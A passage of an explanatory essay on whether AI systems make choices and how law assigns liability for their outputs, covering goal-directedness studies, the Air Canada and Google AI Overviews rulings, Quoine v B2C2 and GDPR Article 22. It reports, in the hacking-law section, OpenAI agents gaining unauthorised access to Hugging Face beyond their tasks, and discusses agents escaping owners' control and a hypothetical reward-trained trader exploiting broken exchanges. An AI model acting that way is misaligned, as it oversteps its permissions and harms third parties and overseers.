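The second test needs only a record of behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of it. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

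P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Something that takes five steps in a corridor with a possible goal at each end, all to the right, could be moving at random or seeking a goal. A device that flips a fair coin at every step would do this with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.031. A goal-seeker that steps the wrong way 10% of the time would do it with probability 0.9⁵ if its goal is on the right and 0.1⁵ if its goal is on the left, which averages about 0.295 if the two goals are equally likely. The five steps are therefore about 9.4 times as likely from the goal-seeker as from the coin-flipping device, which raises the probability of a goal-seeker from 50% to about 90%.

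The result depends heavily on which device the goal-seeker is compared with. Suppose the device is a machine that habitually moves in one direction, equally likely to be left or right, and slips 10% of the time. This machine produces the walk with probability 0.295, the same as the goal-seeker, so the five steps are no evidence for agency over habit. A better experiment would swap the two goals after the fifth step. If the walker then turned round and took five steps the other way, the probability of the whole walk would be about 0.174 for the goal-seeker and 0.000006 for the habitual machine, odds of nearly 30,000 to 1. Most of the evidence comes from changing the situation, as in the test with the mouse.

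Orseau and colleagues guard against a convenient choice of device by averaging over a large family of reactive rules, each of which picks a move based on the last move and whatever is in front. They tested this in a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The method classified a system that ran in circles and another that followed the walls as devices. It classified a system that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, by odds of about 940 to 1. It also classified as an agent a system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

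In another run, the system set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. The calculation favoured classing the system as an agent if the hypothesis allowed its goal to change, and as a device if it did not. A verdict of "device" may therefore mean only that the observer did not think of the right goal. An employee who assumes that the bank's agent is trying to approve good applicants could find its behaviour mechanical, when it is consistently trying to close files quickly.

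### The thermostat objection

If agency requires so little, thermostats may have it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a long-running disagreement over whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave as if they were.

Neither formal test clearly counts a thermostat as an agent. A thermostat alone fails the causal test because, if the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat and its design process pass together, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. On the Bayesian test, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating below 20°C" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is much more agent-like on this test, because its description as a device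 is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

List attributes free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser explains more than not doing so, which excludes thermostats. He also excludes a simple chess computer, because a function from board positions to moves describes it equally well. This second exclusion is less convincing, since the chess computer was Dennett's main example of a machine that people could predict only from the intentional stance. List concedes in a footnote that if the function can be defined only by mentioning the program's objective, the description may still rely on the language of choice.

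List has also relaxed his standard. In a draft from late 2024, he required it to be "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent. By March 2025 he was asking for good explanatory reasons. Under either standard, the case that an AI system chooses depends partly on how hard the system is to explain in other ways, and that could change. If researchers one day traced every step from the applicant's file to the refusal, one reason for saying that the bank's agent chooses would be weaker, even though the agent itself had not changed. List can reply that a complete account of someone's neurons would not show that she never chose anything. That reply is fair if the agent-level explanation still works better for some purposes, but not if people used it only because they didn't know the mechanism.

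*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle, because a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. The functional view can still hold if it treats choice as a matter of degree. Calling a thermostat a very simple chooser is odd but harmless, as long as nobody concludes that it deserves blame for what it does.

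### How goal-directed are language models?

A model that fails a task may lack the ability to do it, or may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model puts towards the goal it is given:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from random actions, and R* is the score it could reach by making full use of its abilities. For example, if a model builds towers averaging 16.6 cm, when random actions would average 15 cm and its abilities would allow 17.4 cm, its goal-directedness is about 0.67. A weak model can have a goal-directedness of 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

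To estimate R*, the researchers tested a model on each part of a job separately, then simulated how it would do on the whole job if it performed each part equally well. One job was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks whose heights could be learned only through noisy measurements. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when only estimating one block's height. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

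Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about each model. All eight date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and it might stop measuring to pursue that goal instead.

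Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate mazes written out as text. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, as one would expect if it was following the layout rather than a habit such as going up and to the right. But in mazes with a key and no door to unlock, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

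They then trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activations. The map was blurry, but it helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Someone following an inaccurate map would make the same kind of mistake, so the result supports the idea that the model acts on something like beliefs. The support is limited, because more than one direction can be optimal in an open maze and some wrong moves will match the map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better overall than they fitted the map.

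The experiment that bears most directly on List's third condition was less successful. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activations as though the goal or the model's own position had moved. The model's choice of moves changed only when they altered every layer, either at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the answer. Altering every layer at the maze tokens is close to giving the model a different maze, so it does not isolate a belief about the goal's location or show that this belief guides the model's moves. They accept that the causal link is still unproven.

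### Choosing and answering for a choice

Even if a language model met all three of List's conditions, it might not be the author of its choices in the sense of being able to answer for them. List regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral cognition. Many animals choose without that capacity. A dog that takes a sausage from the table prefers it to the food in its bowl, but it is not guilty of theft. List says AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility, which implies that choosing alone would not make them responsible now.

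Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control helps to show what is missing. In the chapter summary of Fischer and Ravizza (2012), *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, an agent has guidance control, to a first approximation, when the action comes from the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is weakly reasons-responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it would respond to a good reason to act differently. This condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the bank's agent refused every incomplete file unless the applicant mentioned a strike at her payroll office, and ignored illness, lost post and the bank's own mistakes. It would meet the condition because it responds to one good reason, but its pattern of responses would not make sense.

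Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on moderate reasons-responsiveness. The mechanism must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, but need not act on them every time. Varying the file, as in the earlier example of the closed payroll office, could show whether the bank's agent meets much of this standard, but not whether the mechanism is the agent's own. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) explains that people meet this second condition when they "take responsibility" for the mechanism by seeing themselves as the agents of the behaviour it produces. A model that writes "I take responsibility for this refusal" has not shown that it sees itself this way. The same paper gives a counterexample in which someone meets both conditions but intuitively does not guide the action, so the two conditions may not be enough.

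List compares AI systems with corporations, which he also regards as agents. Economists routinely explain what a firm does by its goals and options, and List thinks firms can meet his conditions even though they run on people and procedures instead of circuits. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that corporations act from their own mechanisms, which respond to reasons, and are not controlled by outside forces. She concludes that they act freely and are morally responsible for what they do.

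If List is right about corporations, the refusal can be a choice by both the bank and its AI agent, just as a committee member's vote and the committee's decision can both be choices. But the comparison with corporations better supports the claim that AI systems make choices than the claim that they are responsible for them. When a customer complains that a lending policy is unfair, the bank can respond to moral reasons because it has people who understand the complaint and can change the policy. The AI agent has no such people inside it, so it would have to understand and respond to those reasons itself.

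## The view that law can assign a choice without settling whether the system chose

Judges held companies to their decisions long before List and Hess asked whether companies really choose. When a court enforces a bank's contract, it checks that someone with authority signed and treats that person's act as the bank's, without asking whether banks have beliefs. On the legal view, courts can treat AI systems in much the same way and leave the argument between Keshet and List to philosophers.

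Employers are a closer comparison because they are liable for harm they never wanted. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, his firm owes the cyclist damages even if it trained him well and told him to slow down. English courts also assigned liability for harm done by animals without having to work out what the animal wanted. The keeper of a dog was liable for a bite if she knew that the dog was apt to bite, and the keeper of a tiger was liable whatever she knew.

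These rules work because there is somebody to sue and, when the law requires a particular state of mind, usually a human who could have had it. When an agent does something nobody asked for, there may be no human who had that state of mind, and if the agent has no owner, there may be nobody to sue either.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin start from a possible loophole. Many laws make liability depend on intention, so if AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability by giving a program work that an employee used to do.

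They would close the loophole with two techniques that courts already use on people. One is to ascribe an intention. If someone throws a brick into a crowd, knowing it will almost certainly hit somebody, a court treats him as if he had wanted to hit somebody. The other is to apply an objective standard, which doesn't depend on what the person actually thought. A driver who sincerely believed he was being careful is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

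Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would then judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by whether they took reasonable care, or by a higher standard where the law already demands one. Replacing a person with software would not lower the duty of care. The program itself would not be liable, but people and organisations could be, because it acted on their behalf, because they trained or supervised it badly, or because they offered it to others when harm was foreseeable.

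Suppose the bank's agent wrongly tells the loan applicant that the bank has approved her €8,000 loan at 4% interest, and she accepts. The bank objects that nobody there decided to lend to her. Contract law already uses an objective standard, so a court would ask how a reasonable customer would have read the message. She could well have taken a 4% offer seriously, though she probably should have suspected a mistake if the rate had been 0.04%. Ayres and Balkin also cite a Connecticut statute under which two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it.

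Defamation is a harder case because, in the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model has no such state of mind, a politician could never win a case about what it wrote. Ayres and Balkin answer that the model is more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist, so its developers should have to choose training data carefully, build filters, test the model and keep updating it. A printed warning would not excuse them from doing so. The actual malice standard can still apply to a person who publishes the output, because people have intentions. Anyone who writes a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not, would be acting with actual malice.

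Ayres and Balkin accept that, under this view, an AI company could be liable for a careless falsehood about a politician when a newspaper would not be. As the Supreme Court explained in *Counterman v. Colorado*, courts require a guilty state of mind partly so that fear of liability does not silence people, and a program cannot feel that fear.

Fear of liability can still deter an AI system's developers, however. A company that fears lawsuits may train its model to refuse all questions about politicians, so its users lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not excuse a malicious speaker just because an audience wants to hear the speech. That is true, but the actual malice rule excuses a merely careless speaker, partly for the audience's benefit. Ayres and Balkin do not explain why an AI system's audience should count for less.

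For copyright, they propose something closer to a checklist, in which AI companies could claim fair use only if they took reasonable steps to avoid copying, such as filtering outputs that closely match the training data. US law now allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for "willful" infringement, which makes little sense for a program with no will. A Senate bill from December 2023 took a similar approach to securities law. It would have removed the need to prove intent and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

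Ayres and Balkin state that today's programs lack intentions of the human kind, but most of their proposal would hold even if they were wrong. If List is right that some systems have beliefs and desires in a minimal sense, the bank still ought to test its agent before letting it write to customers. Only Ayres and Balkin's argument about free speech might fail, because it assumes that programs have no liberty worth protecting.

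### Air Canada's chatbot

A court may need to know little about an AI system to decide a case involving it, as a small claim in British Columbia shows. The case was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

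Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect suggested the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is his description of the argument, though people often quote it as the airline's own. Air Canada's argument was broader and stranger, because it would also have freed the company from liability for information from its human staff.

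Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

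Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place some weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have been a scripted program with no significant learned component. The result would have been the same either way, which strongly supports the legal view in cases like this one.

The decision gives less guidance about what reasonable care involves. Rivers inferred carelessness because the chatbot contradicted the company's own page. That is fair for a scripted program, since somebody could have read the script. But a language model may still give an occasional wrong answer after thorough testing, so a court would have to decide how much testing is enough. Rivers didn't have to consider that question because Air Canada's defence was too weak to raise it.

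### Google's AI Overviews

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted an interim injunction on 28 May over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It did not have to find anyone careless to do so. When somebody typed the name of a publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher and a related company to firms they had nothing to do with, accused them of luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers on what to do. Its first listed source, a law firm's warning about a different business, mentioned neither company.

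The companies complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and directed the companies to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

Google argued in court that it ran a search engine, which automatically displays what other people have published. German courts require a search engine to act only once somebody has notified it of an obvious violation, and Google contended that the complaint had not shown one. It also argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly.

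Under the German civil code, a court can order whoever causes an unlawful interference to stop, without finding them at fault. The judges therefore had to decide whether Google had made the statements itself or had only helped people find other people's statements. They decided that the statements were Google's own, because the overview summarised its sources in new words and a new order, answered the question with a "yes" and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges added that the companies would otherwise have had too little protection, because they could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims, and Google would have had to act only on obvious violations.

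The judges were also not persuaded by the argument about links. A newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. They added that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check it link by link. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement when it assigned liability. It considered whether anybody held the opinions in the overview only when it weighed Google's right to free speech. German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact, and the court classed some of the overview's sentences as opinions. But it gave Google's interest in those sentences less weight because they came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction.

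That is defensible, though it can look inconsistent, because the two rules protect different people. A false accusation damages a publisher's business whether or not anyone believes it, while freedom of opinion mainly protects people who hold opinions, and nobody at Google held this one. Ayres and Balkin make much the same argument about US law.

The injunction forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had pointed out that machine learning had since changed the overview. The judges replied that, with such algorithms, nobody could be sure the statements would not reappear. A newspaper can obey such an order by deleting an article, but Google cannot find and delete one sentence in a model's weights, so it would probably have to filter the outputs. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to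 challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court described the same product very differently. A perfume company had applied to stop Google's AI Overviews from naming its brands in answers about cheap imitations. EU trademark law applies only to someone who actively uses a brand, controls that use and makes it part of their own commercial communication. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google did none of this and rejected the application. The court thought that an ordinary user recognises an overview as a new format for search results, and that the overview's content depends on what other people have published.

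The two courts ruled differently partly because they applied different laws to different facts. The Munich overview contained claims that no source had made, while the Berlin overviews summarised websites that compared perfumes. But the courts also disagreed about control. The Munich judges stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges stressed that Google has no decisive influence on what a given overview contains. Both statements reasonably describe a learned component, because Google trains and instructs the system but does not choose the sentences in its output.

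A supporter of the legal view can accept that the same text counts as Google's under one law and not under another, because the laws have different purposes. They will find it harder to accept that the answer may depend on which facts about Google's control a judge emphasises. Courts can leave open whether the system chose, but they still need a consistent account of what the company controls.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) thinks the Munich court was right. If Google paid people to write the summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes, so excusing it because software wrote them would reward companies for replacing people. He also estimates how many errors Google could be liable for. With errors in about 10% of overviews and five trillion searches a year, there would be some 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That assumes an overview for every search, so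 the real figure must be lower, and most errors harm nobody. Even so, the number of errors helps explain why Google would rather be liable only after a complaint.

### When the law requires knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had to prove what somebody knew, and it lost. Moffatt and the publishers didn't have to prove that anybody knew the statements were false.

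B2C2 traded on the exchange with software written by a Mr Boonen. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside market prices. Short of data, B2C2's program offered to sell ether at a fallback price that Boonen had set in advance, 10 bitcoins for one ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's platform then automatically closed out other customers' positions at that price. The next day Quoine discovered the trades and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

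Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. *Algorithmic contracts* explains that a contract is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, also lets a court set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But only programs had taken part in these trades, and no person on either side knew about them when they happened.

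SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform* quotes the trial judge's holding that, for deterministic programs, the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when he wrote the software. On appeal, four of the five judges kept this approach but, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, would also count anything the programmer learned up to the moment of the contract. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the offer and, if so, whether he was trying to take advantage of that mistake.

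The majority found that Boonen lacked the necessary knowledge because he had not foreseen the chain of failures that led to the trades. He had sent an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which Asia Law Network takes as a sign that he was not plotting. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

Lord Mance dissented and proposed adapting the rules of equity to computerised trading (Robotics Law Journal, 2020). His test was whether a reasonable trader who learned of these trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Any trader would have seen that at 250 times the market price, so Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

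The majority's reasoning relies on B2C2's program being deterministic. Clifford Chance defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the programmer's knowledge mattered because such a program is bound by the parameters he sets. Boonen knew what the program would do when data went missing because he had written the rule for it.

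A learned component can meet one half of that definition without meeting the other. The bank's scoring model is deterministic in the first sense, because it gives the applicant 19% every time it runs, but no programmer wrote that response or could have predicted it. The majority's reasoning depends on whether somebody wrote the rule, which the absence of randomness doesn't establish.

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model on simulated trading and rewarded it for profit. Suppose also that in a few simulations the exchange broke down and accepted an absurd price, so the reward made the model more likely to quote such prices whenever data went missing. The model would then exploit broken exchanges without anyone at B2C2 knowing. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would keep the money, and its position would be safer the less its engineers understood the model.

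The longer period helps a little because it covers engineers who notice the behaviour in testing before the trade. A court could also find that engineers who missed it should have known, because a competent developer would have tested for it. The court would then be judging the developer's care, as Ayres and Balkin recommend, and the programmer's actual state of mind would hardly matter.

Lord Mance's approach would work unchanged for a learned model, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would think of the price, not on how the program arrived at it. Its drawback is that traders need to be certain a completed trade will stand, and a rule that easily covers a price 250 times too high is much harder to apply to one that is 50% too high.

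### Intent in hacking law

Judges can adapt a rule of equity, but they have much less freedom with a criminal statute. In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was a major topic at the Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September where Paul Ohm gave the testimony mentioned earlier. His doubts came from the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires that access be intentional.

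If an employee tells an agent to break into a competitor's server, the intention is hers, and the agent is a hacking tool like any other. If she gives it an ordinary task and it enters somebody else's system along the way, she intended the task but not the access. Courts usually find a company's intention in its employees, and here no employee intended the access. Even if List is right and the agent had a goal of its own, it could not be a defendant, because it is not a person under the statute. Victims can sue for damages under the same law, but the same wording applies to their claims.

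A court might try to ascribe an intention to the agent, as Ayres and Balkin suggest, and then attribute that intention to the company. This is easier to defend as a basis for compensation than for a conviction. US courts resolve real doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and punishing a company for an intention that no person had would be a large step. A judge also cannot read "intentionally" as "carelessly". If Congress wants to punish companies for failing to contain their agents, it will need to create that offence.

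Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a middle course in which courts would decide, for each legal doctrine, whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Courts would use a list of factors and would not make the system a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* draws on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. Judges who followed this proposal would hear much of the evidence from the debate about functional choice. They would have to ask whether the agent pursues goals, though they could leave open whether it has a mind.

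Civil claims are another option. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Ohm thought existing laws might provide some avenues. The day before he testified, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access by the company or its agents, but not damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

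Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, prefers a simpler rule, "if you break it, you pay for it". He is planning a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under such a rule, compensation would not depend on intention, just as it already doesn't when a keeper is liable for harm done by a tiger.

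Many in his party disagree. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) describes Democrats calling for new rules in early December while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. The Republican complaint is strong where liability does not require intent, as in much of the consumer protection law that Ferguson enforces. It is weaker for hacking, where the statute's wording leaves a gap.

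### Systems without an accountable owner

So far there has always been a company to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed a classification of AI systems that also covers those with no company to sue. It sorts systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be made to answer for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that they took it from medieval English animal law, which treated safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves differently.

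| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for business owners | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

The city chatbot is New York's MyCity, which told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city remains responsible for correcting them and compensating anyone they harm. Systems classed as pit bulls need closer regulation, and the bank's agent would probably be one. For systems classed as foxes, the Harvard group would reserve liability for people who deliberately release a malicious model or are extremely careless.

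For cases in the left-hand column, the classification mostly restates ordinary liability in a memorable way. The wolves are the reason to have the classification, but they are also where it offers victims the least. Medieval communities killed wolves, which prevented further attacks but did not compensate the owners of the lost sheep.

It is also easy to call a system a wolf too soon. Farrar gives the OpenAI agents of July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario, but everyone knows whose agents they were. A system that escapes its owner's control still has an owner, just as a pit bull that slips its lead does. If escape alone made a system a wolf, companies would have less to fear from the accidents they most need to prevent.

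Which column a system falls in also depends on the law. A rule that every agent must be registered to a person, as many places require for dogs, would move some systems to the left. Publishing a model's weights moves it to the right, because the developer can no longer recall the copies. A regulator could therefore use the classification to decide which systems should not be released without an owner.

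Limited legal personhood takes the opposite approach and makes the system itself the defendant. The law could let the system hold money, carry insurance and be sued, as a company can, without giving it rights like a human being's. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced autonomous robots, so that they could compensate for the damage they cause, but the Commission did not propose one.

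The main objection, which lies behind Bryson's remark about the ultimate shell company, is that a company could avoid liability by making its AI system a separate legal person. Suppose a bank registered its lending agent as a person with €50,000 in its account, and the agent then wrongly refused thousands of applicants, who lost €2 million in total. They could recover 2.5% of their losses, while the bank kept whatever it had earned from the agent's work. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but lawmakers can require the bank to insure its agent without making the agent a person.

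Supporters can answer that companies also limit their owners' liability, and few people want to abolish companies. But companies have directors, as the economist Shruti Rajagopalan points out in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces. She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real difficulty is enforcement.

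Gervais and Nay also think that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood by attributing an agent's conduct to the people behind it. That works for the bank's agent but not for a true wolf, which has nobody behind it. Personhood does not obviously work for a true wolf either. If a self-sustaining network of agents held money under its own name, victims would at least have something to claim against, but somebody would have to register the network, fund it and keep it insured. If the authorities could find a person to do that, they could hold that person responsible instead.

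## When does an output count as a decision?

The courts in the Air Canada and Google cases had to work out whose statement an output was, but under the rules on automated decisions, courts must first work out whether there was a decision and at which step it was made. The refusal of the €8,000 loan had four steps: the risk manager set the 15% cutoff, the model estimated a 19% risk of default, a second program marked the file "refuse", and the clerk sent the letter.

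If the letter was the decision, a person made it and the rules on automated decisions do not apply. If the mark was the decision, the bank made an automated decision. If the score was the decision, whoever calculated it made the decision, and that may be another company. The cutoff was a human choice, but it was a policy for all applicants, and these rules cover decisions about individuals.

### The word "solely" in Article 22

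Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A refused loan meets the last condition, because the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. "Automated processing" covers much more than AI. A spreadsheet that rejects everyone who earns less than a salary set by the bank would count.

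A bank that makes such decisions must rely on an exception for contracts, legal authorisation or explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. It must also give her information about the logic involved. A bank that wants to avoid these requirements has a reason to put a clerk at the end of the process.

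In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They thereby rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one click by one employee would be enough to avoid the article. A clerk who sees "refuse" and sends the standard letter does not meet this requirement, but it is less clear whether a clerk who glances at the file first does.

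### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to pay what they owe. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

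SCHUFA had a reasonable argument that its scores were not decisions, since people don't ordinarily call a prediction a decision. It also lent no money itself, and a score that led one bank to refuse a loan might have been good enough for another.

The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that it could, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

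The judges considered the three conditions in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, so the judges concluded that the word was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate someone. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

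If the decision is the score rather than the bank's refusal, "solely" applies to the calculation of the score, in which no human took part. A court then doesn't have to examine what the clerk did to establish that the decision was automated, because the clerk acts only after the score has been calculated. The clerks' work is still relevant, because a bank whose clerks often depart from the score may not be drawing strongly on it.

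The CJEU wanted to close a loophole that appears when companies split the work. If only the bank's refusal could be a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic of her score. The bank might owe her that information, but it generally would not have it. OQ could therefore learn nothing even if both companies followed the rules. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that the ruling places the duty to comply with Article 22 on the credit agency and not just on the lender.

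SCHUFA therefore needed an exception of its own. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German statute on credit scores provided one, because it covers using a score and does not mention creating one. The CJEU left that court to decide whether the statute met the GDPR's requirements.

### When the use of a score makes it a decision

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks. The same score could therefore be a decision when sold to one bank but only information when sold to another. An agency cannot tell which it is by inspecting its own software, and it usually calculates the score before it knows what the lender will do. This is awkward but manageable, because agencies sell scores to lenders who want to rely on them, and they can ask those lenders how often a low score leads to a refusal.

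It is less clear how the judgment applies to the loan in this example, because the bank runs the supplier's model itself. The CJEU described the loophole as a risk where three parties are involved, whereas here the same company produces the score and refuses the loan. The bank could argue that its score is only a step towards the clerk's decision. Although the judgment does not settle the point, that argument looks weak, because the CJEU's reading of "decision" does not depend on who runs the model, and a bank should not be able to avoid a duty by bringing its scoring in-house.

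Having a supplier host the model would not necessarily shift the duty to the supplier either. If the supplier scored applicants only on the bank's instructions, it would be a processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, and the bank would remain the controller. SCHUFA was different because it ran its scoring as its own business.

### Decisions as one kind of output

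Under the AI Act, the 19% is a prediction. Predictions and decisions are two of the four kinds of output listed in the definition of an AI system. To meet that definition, a system must infer how to generate such outputs and be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after deployment, but it does not have to.

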